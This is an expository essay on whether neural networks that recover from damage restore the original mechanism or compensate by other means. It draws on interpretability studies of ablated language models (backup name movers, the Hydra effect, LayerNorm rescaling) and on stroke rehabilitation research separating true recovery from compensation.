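# Repair versus compensation in neural networks that recover from damage

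## What does it mean to damage a language model and see it recover?

A neural network that loses some of its parts often keeps, or soon regains, the behaviour those parts produced. One of the best-studied cases is in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Three of its components normally supply the name that completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues switched off all three in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and the model's margin in favour of "Mary" shrank by only 5%.

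Other components had evidently taken over. In most recoveries it is much harder to tell what happened, because the output looks the same whether the old mechanism came back or a different one replaced it. A mechanism here means the computation that produces a behaviour and the parts that carry it out. Recovery is restoration if the original parts do the original computation again, and compensation if the behaviour comes back by other means. Neurologists make a similar distinction for patients after brain injury. The difference matters to anyone who has studied a model's internals and wants to keep relying on the findings, because findings about the old mechanism still describe a restored model but may describe a compensating one badly, even if its test scores are all fine.

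### Inside a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. The MLP works on one position at a time, and its individual units are called neurons.

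What ties the parts together is the residual stream, a way of looking at the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream is a running sum, one for each position. It starts as the token's own vector, and every head and every MLP reads the sum, computes something and adds the result back in. If $x$ is the stream as it enters a layer, $h_j$ the layer's heads and $m$ its MLP, then

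$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x').$$

Because the parts only add to a shared sum, a head in layer 2 can pass information straight to a head in layer 9. When damage stops one part from contributing, every later part reads a different sum and may respond differently, even if it is undamaged.

After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of the competing wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. It gave the right name an average probability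 of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to".

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each part computes. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset.

### Switching parts off

Ablation means switching off a part of a model to see what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests what the region did. A transformer can't just skip an attention head, because the later layers use its output. The experimenter has to replace that output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result considerably.

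Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They note that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts may depend on a head's average output as a constant background. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, so the average still showed that a head was outputting a name, but not which one. Resample ablation replaces the part's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input. "Activation patching" means nearly the same thing, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the two terms interchangeably.

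All three methods do more than remove information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the substitute value gives later parts something misleading or unlike what they received in training. To estimate the split, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a part. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, the damage under that constant was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the ordinary methods comes from spoofing. Two studies that each report, say, 80% recovery from ablating the same head may therefore be describing recovery from different damage if one used zeros and the other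 used means.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The Mary-and-John task is called indirect object identification (IOI). "John" is the subject and "Mary" is the indirect object. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this and described the result as a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together produce one behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

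Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position just after it, so the position of "went" holds information about the first "John". Induction heads use that information at the second "John". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a pattern-completion rule. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, they instead signal that "John" has occurred before and where. Duplicate-token heads provide much the same signal by attending directly from the second "John" to the first.

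At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and pass it on to the name movers, which turns the name movers' attention away from both occurrences of "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. These name movers are the three heads in the opening example. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

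The seventh class consists of the backup name movers. A backup head contributes little to a task until the heads that normally do it are ablated. Wang and colleagues found eight by removing the name movers and looking for the heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer. Even in this well-mapped example, the backup heads do not all do what the originals did. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mainly follow the subject.

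With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the 26 heads still produce 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, they found sets for which the two logit differences differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out parts of the model that contribute to IOI.

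Another worry is that circuits found by automatic methods may consist largely of parts that are important for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, including IOI, in five models of two to four billion parameters. Under one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Under another, the difference was 5.4 points. The IOI circuit is more informative than a list of important parts because each class of heads has a described role that researchers can check again after damage. This is probably why so many studies of recovery use it.

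### Kinds of damage

Ablation is temporary. The weights stay as they were, and the part works normally again on the next run.

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a model, usually to make it smaller. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed heads or neurons from GPT-2 small without retraining it. After they deleted 30% of the MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, all 26 heads of the IOI circuit were still in place. Yet the model picked the right name only 17.7% of the time, down from 94.8%, and the average logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48. One of the main name movers still copied names, but it put an attention weight of 0.60 on the subject and 0.12 on the indirect object. The heads had lost the information they depended on, so the presence of the old parts is not evidence that the old mechanism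 is intact.

Other studies remove whole layers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two of the sixteen layers of a small Llama model. The model could no longer call software functions correctly, and it kept 43% of its original score for following instructions.

Training on bad data damages a model by altering its weights, without removing any heads. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06.

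Damaging a model's input is different from damaging the model itself. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the prompts of five models and studied the cases in which the models still answered correctly. The models were intact, so there was nothing to rebuild, and Garg and Beck treat this kind of recovery as related to recovery from ablation but distinct from it. The same ambiguity still arises, since they note that an unchanged answer does not establish that the model carried out the same computation.

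### Recovery with and without retraining

Some recovery happens immediately. In the name-mover experiment, the weights never changed, and the backup heads responded in the same run in which the name movers were missing. This is usually called self-repair, and it can use only what the model already contains.

Other recovery needs retraining. Dhoka and colleagues followed their deletions with a short fine-tuning run, which people who prune models call healing. After one million tokens, the Llama model had returned to 83% of its original scores, averaged over six abilities. Chhabra and colleagues retrained their corrupted models on correct sentences, and performance returned. Because retraining changes the weights, it can in principle rebuild an old mechanism, build a new one elsewhere, or do some of each.

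The kind of damage limits which kinds of recovery are possible. While an attention head stays ablated, it cannot resume its work, so self-repair is compensation by definition. A deleted layer cannot come back either, and it is an open question whether the remaining layers take over its computation or produce the same behaviour in another way. Bad training leaves every part in place, so recovery could involve either restoration or compensation, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

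### The recovery fraction

The standard way to put a number on recovery is the share of the lost performance that has returned. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, a penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. The recovery fraction is

$$\frac{\text{damaged loss} - \text{recovered loss}}{\text{damaged loss} - \text{original loss}}.$$

The recovery fraction is 0 if none of the lost performance has come back and 1 if all of it has. Accuracy can be used instead of loss, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025), whose title describes one procedure as both restoring and compensation, reports results for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Pruning lowered its average accuracy from 59.99% to 57.54%, and the paper's method raised it to 59.76%. The recovery fraction is 2.22 divided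 by 2.45, or about 0.91.

The fraction is sensitive to measurement error when the damage is small. In that example, the pruning did so little harm that an error of half a point in the final accuracy would change the fraction by 0.2. The fraction can also exceed 1 if retraining teaches the model something it did poorly before the damage, which is why Dhoka and colleagues cap their scores. Self-repair is harder to measure because the compensation happens in the same run as the damage, so researchers never observe the damaged loss on its own and have to estimate it.

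How much performance a damaged model keeps also depends on the test. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative MLPs ("experts") and a router that picks a few for each token. They deleted a quarter of the experts and replaced each with a constant equal to its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but 5–65% of their score on grade-school mathematics and at most 17% on coding.

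The main problem is that the fraction measures only outputs, and different computations can give the same outputs. This would be true even if the fraction were measured perfectly and equalled 1 on every test. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two identical circuits in parallel. Either circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one does not change the loss.

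Differences in mechanism do show up on unusual inputs. Since GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating both names would mislead it. They inserted a short sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and the gift, so that her name also occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. A model that had relearned the task without detecting duplicates could still have a recovery fraction of 1 on the ordinary sentences, but it would presumably not share this weakness and would have others that nobody had thought to look for.

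## How do neurologists separate restored function from compensation?

A person who cannot pick up a glass in the week after a stroke may do it easily two months later. The arm may move as it used to, or the person may have found another way to reach the glass. In 2016 the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, a group of researchers, met in Philadelphia to agree on terms for these outcomes. Bernhardt, Hayward and colleagues (2017) published the result in *Agreed definitions and a shared vision for new standards in stroke recovery*.

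The Roundtable defines true recovery as the return of some or all of the behaviours a patient had before the injury, which requires neural repair. Compensation means reaching a goal by a new approach. It may require learning, but it does not require neural repair. For example, someone who can no longer speak and points at words on a communication board is compensating. Bernhardt and colleagues criticize trials for often using outcome measures that can't distinguish the two, so a treatment can succeed without researchers learning how it worked.

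In 2009, Levin, Kleim and Wolf proposed an earlier scheme that applies the distinction at three levels. Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues (2024) summarise this scheme in *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke*.

| Level | Recovery | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tissue | The damaged area works again | Other brain regions assume its functions |
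| Body function | The patient makes the same movement as before | The patient makes a different movement |
| Activity | The patient does the task with the usual limb | The patient does it with another limb or body part |

Compensation can mean either relocation or substitution. In relocation, another brain region takes over the original computation and drives the old movement in the old way. In substitution, the patient achieves the same goal with a new movement, so a different computation has replaced the original one. The Roundtable's definitions handle substitution well but leave open whether relocation counts as neural repair.

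### Reaching for a glass

The same patient can count as recovered at one level and as compensating at another. *How deep is your recovery* (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A healthy person who reaches for a glass flexes the shoulder and extends the elbow, perhaps leaning forward a little. Some stroke patients hardly extend the arm and instead bend the trunk forward until the hand reaches the glass. They have recovered at the level of the hand, since it reaches the glass and moves it, but not at the level of the joints, where the trunk is compensating for the elbow.

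The distinction also depends on how the task is worded. Early after a stroke, a patient may move a glass with the unaffected arm. This is recovery if the task is "move the glass", but compensation if the task is "move the glass with the affected arm". Caronni and colleagues conclude that one can't tell recovery from compensation without specifying the task and the variable to measure. They propose six levels, in descending order: behaviour, the path of the hand, the joints, the muscles, the neural circuits and individual neurons. Clinicians should then ask how far down these levels the recovery extends.

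This is a good argument against using the two words loosely, but a much weaker one against the distinction itself, because once the task and the level are fixed, whether the elbow extends is a question of fact. When two treatments help patients equally in daily life, Caronni and colleagues still prefer the one that restores more of the underlying physiology.

Their definition of recovery is not quite settled, though. In one place it means any measurable improvement in a variable, and in another it means a return to the normal range. A patient who regains half of normal elbow extension has recovered by the first definition but not the second.

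The distinction is hardest to draw at the neural level. Caronni and colleagues assume that in a patient whose lesion has been stable for months, lost neurons do not grow back in significant numbers, so any recovery must depend on surviving neurons. They therefore consider recovery at this level to be always a form of compensation. Hylin, Kerr and Holden (2017), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury*, describe a similarly strict view, on which true recovery would require replacing the lost neurons and their connections. Bernhardt and colleagues, however, write that patients nearly always achieve some true recovery. Researchers on each side could agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether to call the recovery true. The strict criterion is also of little use for telling stroke patients apart, because none of them can meet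 it. This is probably the best reason to judge recovery at the level of movement and describe the neural changes separately.

### How function returns in the brain

Some lost function returns because the tissue never died. The penumbra, the area around the core of a stroke, is reversibly damaged, and its cells can work again once blood flow returns and the swelling goes down. *Accounting for the valley of recovery during post-stroke rehabilitation training* (Izawa, Higo and Murata, 2022) gives this as the usual explanation for recovery without training. This is restoration at every level because the original tissue resumes its original function.

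Diaschisis is a loss of function in intact regions far from the lesion. Hylin and colleagues describe a fall in metabolic activity across the damaged hemisphere. As diaschisis fades, those regions start working normally again, which also counts as restoration. Diaschisis also makes a deficit soon after an injury poor evidence of what the destroyed tissue did, because part of the deficit comes from tissue that is still there.

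Other regions may also take over. When researchers destroyed the hand area of the primary motor cortex in monkeys, the hand area of the ventral premotor cortex in the same hemisphere expanded. Hylin and colleagues report that this expansion correlated with better movement. *Functional compensation after lesions* (Kaiser, 2020) describes kittens that lost their primary visual areas in the first weeks of life and appear to have come to rely on a neighbouring region, PMLS. Neurons there responded to the direction of motion more than they had before the lesion, and became newly selective for the orientation of edges.

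Kaiser asked whether anatomy could have predicted which region took over. Of 62 candidates, PMLS had the connections most similar to those of the lost areas, measured across the whole network. It ranked second on a simpler count of shared direct connections. This is one case, and Kaiser knew the answer beforehand, but it is plausible that a region can take over a function only if it receives the right inputs.

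Finally, the patient or animal can learn a new strategy. Squirrel monkeys with motor cortex damage regain the ability to take food pellets, but according to Hylin and colleagues, they use fundamentally different movements than before the damage.

These routes affect each other. After damage to one side of a rodent's sensorimotor cortex, the animal relies on its good forelimb, and neurons in the undamaged hemisphere grow extra dendrites, the branches that receive signals. When Jones and Schallert restrained the good limb, the extra growth did not occur, so it was at least partly a result of the animal's reliance on that limb. *Motor compensation and its effects on neural reorganization after stroke* (2017) describes compensatory movement as potentially a dominant force in the brain's remodelling after a stroke, with mixed effects on function.

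### The dispute over cortical reorganisation

Takeover is the most contested of these routes. For most of the twentieth century neuroscientists believed that the adult nervous system was fixed, as Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014) recount in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization and the parallel development of CI therapy*. They trace the change of opinion partly to primate experiments of the 1960s and 1970s. Surgeons removed all sensation from one forelimb, which left it useless, and behavioural training then brought it back into use. The experiments are good evidence that adults can regain lost function, but on their own they do not show that any area of cortex took on a new function.

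Makin and Krakauer argued in 2023 against the claim that cortex takes on new functions. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* reports a finding that is consistent with their view. A woman with tetraplegia controlled a virtual hand through electrodes in her posterior parietal cortex by attempting to move one finger at a time. Her neural activity still had the structure that brain scans find in the motor cortex of able-bodied people. This structure persisted over many sessions, even though it contributed to errors in controlling the virtual hand that should have led her brain to change it. However, she is only one patient, and the finding concerns cortex in someone who could no longer move her hand. It provides little evidence about cortex that may have taken over a function from a damaged neighbouring area.

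The kittens are harder for a sceptic to explain, because orientation selectivity was new to PMLS. But their brains were still developing, and PMLS already processed visual information. Much of what looks like a new function could be an old one that the region strengthened.

*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* makes the dispute more tractable by separating two explanations of recovery after brain damage. In the first, a different cognitive process produces the behaviour and every region keeps its old role. In the second, an undamaged region takes over the computation that the damaged one used to perform. If a region has been repurposed, its previous function should suffer. Human Kinetics' *Recovery and compensation in human movement* asserts that performance often does decline in behaviours that the repurposed networks used to support. Few studies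 of recovery look for such a decline, since they mostly measure the behaviour that came back.

### Two macaques and a dip in success

The clearest example of an animal switching from a compensatory movement back to its original one comes from a macaque experiment that Murata and others published in 2008. Izawa and colleagues later reanalysed the data from two of the monkeys.

The monkeys practised picking food pellets out of small wells for 13 days, using a precision grip, which pinches the pellet between the tips of the thumb and index finger. The researchers then injected ibotenic acid, which kills neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Training resumed within days, starting with the largest of five well sizes and moving to a smaller size after the monkey had retrieved 1,000 pellets. In separate daily tests, the researchers used all five sizes and classified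 each grip by watching the video frame by frame.

Monkey R at first used a substitute grip, keeping its thumb still and moving mainly its index finger to trap the pellet against the back of the thumb. Its success rate rose with this grip. Around day 20 it began to use the precision grip again, and after day 30 it did so much more often. Its success rate dropped at both points, then rose again. Izawa and colleagues call the drop a recovery valley and note that similar drops occur in squirrel monkeys and in human patients who switch back to a harder, original movement.

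Their explanation begins with a simple average. If $q_p$ and $q_c$ are the shares of attempts with the precision and the compensatory grip, and $P_p$ and $P_c$ are the success rates of each, then overall success is

$$P = q_p P_p + q_c P_c.$$

Suppose the substitute grip works 90% of the time and the half-recovered precision grip 50% of the time. A monkey that moves from using the precision grip on 10% of attempts to using it on 60% will see its overall success fall from 86% to 66%, although neither skill has got worse. (These figures are only an illustration.)

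The rest of the model describes how each skill develops. The precision skill $x_p$ changes from one training trial $k$ to the next according to

$$x_p(k+1) = \alpha_p x_p(k) + \beta_p u_p(k) + \beta_{\text{int}} u_c(k).$$

Here $u_p$ is 1 if the monkey used the precision grip on that trial and 0 otherwise, and $u_c$ is defined the same way for the substitute grip. The retention rate $\alpha_p$ determines how much skill carries over to the next trial, and $\beta_p$ is the gain from practice. The interaction term $\beta_{\text{int}}$ is the gain in one grip from practising the other. The substitute grip has an equation of the same form. Performance also improves with the logarithm of the number of days since the lesion, whether or not the monkey practises.

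The model had to include spontaneous recovery to fit the data well. The Akaike information criterion rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. For Monkey R, a model with training alone scored 463, while the best model with spontaneous recovery scored 299. For the other animal, Monkey N, the scores were 1,326 and 970.

For Monkey R, the interaction term influenced the dips most. Both dips deepened when Izawa and colleagues set it to zero in simulation and disappeared when they doubled it. Practice with the substitute grip apparently helped the original one return, perhaps because both use the index finger and share some neurons. Compensation does not always help in this way. *Considerations for developing complex post-stroke upper limb behavioural interventions* distinguishes compensation that enables a reduction in impairment from compensation that hinders it.

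The evidence is limited to two monkeys and ten selected days of video from each, mostly from around the dip. The model takes each monkey's choice of grip as given, so it cannot explain why they switched. Monkey N also behaved differently, using both grips from early on. Its success fell sharply when it went back to the substitute grip between days 32 and 37, by which time its precision grip was the better of the two. The dip therefore seems to mark a switch to whichever skill is weaker at the time, and a falling score does not in itself mean that the original movement is coming back.

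Monkey R shows that success alone can be a misleading measure of recovery. Its score rose while it was compensating and fell when its original grip began to return. It then truly recovered as judged by its movements, but not by its neurons, because the acid had destroyed the original cells and others must have supported the grip. Training also seems to have mattered, since a monkey that didn't receive it used only the substitute grip in the tests.

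### Degeneracy and redundancy

The two grips, like the two ways of reaching for a glass, are examples of degeneracy, the ability of different structures to produce the same output. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, distinguish degeneracy from redundancy, in which the elements are interchangeable. Redundant elements respond alike in every situation, so conditions that make one fail will make the others fail. Degenerate elements produce the same output in some conditions and different outputs in others.

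Telling degeneracy from redundancy therefore requires observing a system under more than one set of conditions. Paclet and Duprat cite an experiment on two versions of a circuit that drives a crab's stomach. The two behaved alike at baseline and differently under one perturbation, but remained indistinguishable under another. A test that finds no difference may have used the wrong perturbation.

Whether recovery counts as restoration or compensation also depends on which output one chooses, much as Caronni and colleagues found that it depends on the task. For example, two patterns of spinal activity may bend the elbow by nearly the same angle while the motor neurons fire at different times. The patterns are equivalent when judged by the angle but not by the timing.

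Kaiser defines the order of degeneracy as the smallest number of regions one must remove before the function is lost. If the order is two, removing either region alone leaves the behaviour intact, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Measuring the difference

The most direct method is to record the movement. The first Roundtable agreed that standard clinical scales do not capture the quality of movement well enough to separate restitution from compensation. *Standardized measurement of quality of upper limb movement after stroke* (Kwakkel, Van Wegen and colleagues, 2019) gives the second Roundtable's recommendations for measuring it. In one test, the patient sits with the trunk strapped to a backrest and the forearm in a supporting device, and reaches at least 15 times for each of several targets. The strap keeps the patient from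 leaning forward, so the patient has to reach using the shoulder and elbow. Cameras record the whole path of the hand, which researchers can compare with the paths of people without a disability. In another test, the patient drinks from a cup using any strategy, and three-dimensional tracking shows which strategy the patient used.

The strap changes the conditions so that extending the elbow and leaning forward are no longer equivalent ways to reach the glass, as Paclet and Duprat's argument requires. The drinking task leaves the conditions unchanged and is used to examine how the patient moves. Each test makes up for a weakness in the other, since a patient may be able to extend the elbow with the strap on and still lean forward at home.

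Researchers have been slow to use such methods for this purpose. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* reviewed 32 studies that tracked patients' reaching over time, and none explicitly addressed the distinction between restitution and compensation. Therapists' visual judgments are not an obvious replacement for cameras, either. Sauerzopf and colleagues asked 22 therapists to rate compensation in videos of seven patients drinking. The therapists agreed well on some phases of the movement but poorly on its smoothness and on the coordination between joints. The estimates were so uncertain that the team advises against treating therapists' ratings alone as the ground truth.

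A rougher approach is to compare a score for impairment with a score for everyday function. Frenkel-Toledo, Ofir-Geva and colleagues did this in *Stroke Lesion Impact on Lower Limb Function* (2021) for 67 patients at least a year after their strokes. They scored impairment with the Fugl-Meyer scale, which mainly measures leg control, and function with a short timed walk in which patients could use a cane or brace. Walking speed depended on damage to more brain structures than leg control did, which would make sense if walking also draws on whatever patients need to compensate. However, the results for patients with left-sided damage were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sauerzopf and colleagues also doubt that the arm version of the Fugl-Meyer scale can separate recovered movement from compensation.

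None of these methods identifies the tissue responsible, though brain imaging can suggest candidates. *Peripheral Nervous System Reconstruction Reroutes Cortical Motor Output* lists typical findings after damage to the central nervous system, including excess activity in secondary areas and in the matching areas of the opposite hemisphere. But an active region may be producing the behaviour, interfering with it, or doing neither.

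An experimenter can test for compensation by disrupting the region suspected of taking over the lost function. If the recovered movement fails, and the same disruption has little effect in healthy subjects, the region has probably taken on a new role. The result is ambiguous if the movement persists, because another region may have compensated for the disruption.

Hylin and colleagues describe an animal experiment that applies similar reasoning to a harmful pathway. After a stroke, making an animal use its good forelimb worsens the later recovery of the bad one. The suspected cause was connections between the hemispheres through the corpus callosum. In animals whose corpus callosum had been cut, training the good limb did not affect the bad one. This result supports the idea that the connections carry the interference, and a scan of their activity could not have established their role. The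 experiment does not identify a region that took over the lost function.

Under the clinical definitions, a before-and-after score is therefore not enough to show true recovery. True recovery means that the patient does a task the same way as before the injury, so the test needs a record of how they did it then. Patients rarely have one, so clinicians use healthy people for comparison, whereas researchers can record an artificial network before they damage it. The test must also measure the movement itself, at a level chosen in advance, and include conditions in which the likely compensatory strategies would fail. Passing the test shows only that the old movement has returned. Showing that the old tissue produces it, or that another region has taken over, requires an experiment that interferes with the tissue thought to be responsible.

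## What takes over at once when part of a model is removed?

Researchers studying self-repair have often disrupted the parts of a language model that may have taken over a lost function. This takes a few lines of code, whereas disrupting the equivalent tissue in a patient is difficult. Because self-repair happens without retraining, any genuine recovery must be relocation or substitution. Some apparent recovery occurs only because the ablation changes the output in ways that mask the damage, without any part taking over the lost function.

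### Direct effects

To say how much a model has compensated, one needs to know how far the output would have fallen without compensation. The residual stream makes an estimate possible, because the final sum is simply the total of what every part has added. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, build their measure on this fact. Let $c_i$ be the output of part $i$ at the position where the model predicts the next token. Let $S$ be the number by which LayerNorm, the model's final rescaling step, divides the sum, and let $u$ be the vector that converts the result into the right token's logit. Leaving out a constant,

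$$\text{logit} = \frac{u \cdot \sum_i c_i}{S} = \sum_i \frac{u \cdot c_i}{S}.$$

The term for part $i$ is its direct effect (DE), the amount its output adds directly to the right token's logit, not counting its effect through later parts that read that output.

If nothing later in the model reacted, ablating a head would change the logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Self-repair is the discrepancy between the two:

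$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

When the replacement output comes from an unrelated text, its direct effect is usually close to zero. Self-repair is then roughly the head's original direct effect minus the fall in the logit. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

The self-repair measure is a net figure. An ablation may lead some later parts of the model to compensate while depriving others of an input they need, and the two changes partly cancel. When a head with a positive direct effect has negative self-repair, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The measure is also not very useful for heads that work mainly by passing information to other heads, such as the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, because they have little direct effect to repair.

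### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first well-documented case in 2022, the backup name movers of GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding such heads and measures in more detail how they take over. In the intact model, the logit difference was 2.57, of which the eight backups directly contributed 0.57. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only to 2.29, while the backups' contribution rose to 1.68. The more name movers Gong and colleagues removed, the more the backups contributed.

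They then removed the name movers while holding the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response is a cause of the recovery. The drop is smaller than the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, which suggests that other parts responded when the backups could not. Gong and colleagues also found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

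IOI is a narrow task and GPT-2 small is a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated all the heads in an attention layer at once. In most cases this did less harm than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though it also deprived later layers of input.

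In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Many later MLPs had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest when the researchers ablated middle layers, where attention and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for much more of the response when they ablated early layers, but almost all of it came from the MLPs when they ablated layer 23.

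It is unclear how completely layer 20 takes over from layer 18. It may only promote the same answer, or it may also supply later layers with the information that layer 18 would have given them. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing the two would require ablating several layers in combination.

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text instead of selected prompts. They ablated heads one at a time in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open models) and in Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but on average the repair was incomplete.

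Repair varied widely around these averages. For a single head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but the size of that effect was not clearly related to how much the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda ablated the head. They reject any simple rule, such as a constant 70% repair for all late heads, and doubt that a single mechanism could explain the results.

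### Rescaling by LayerNorm

One cause of self-repair involves no other head or neuron. The number $S$ by which LayerNorm divides the final sum is proportional to the sum's length as a vector. A head that strongly supports the right answer tends to point the same way as many other parts, so removing it usually makes the sum shorter. The divisor then falls from $S$ to $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

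$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where the logit on the right is the original one, measured from the average over the vocabulary.

Suppose this logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. The formula for self-repair gives 0.18, even though every other part of the model has produced the same output as before.

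Pythia models are convenient for checking LayerNorm's effect, because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so only LayerNorm follows the last heads. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the right answer's logit even where the head had been supporting that answer.

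Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as only a rough indication. On many tokens the rescaling was larger than the head's direct effect, so to get a usable average they capped each token's share at 100% and counted negative shares as zero. This repair is a side effect of the ablation and depends on the replacement value the experimenter chooses, which is a good reason to be wary of self-repair measured with zero ablation.

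### Parts that stop opposing the answer

An ablation can also do little harm because a later part had been cancelling most of what the ablated part did. McGrath and colleagues show the difference between this and a real takeover with a toy model. An early part receives an input $u$ and outputs $x$, which equals $u$ as long as the part is intact. The output of the whole model is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

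where $f$ is what a later part adds. If $f = -x$, the later part erases whatever the early part wrote. The output is 0 with or without the early part. Now suppose instead that $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is anything else. The later part is inactive until the early one fails, and then it supplies the missing value, so the output is always $u$. Ablating the early part has no effect in either model, but only in the second does another part do its job.

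Erasure in real models is partial. Rushing and Nanda describe an early part that adds $x$ to a logit and a later part that responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. When the early part is removed, the later part stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the measured self-repair is $0.7x$. They call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

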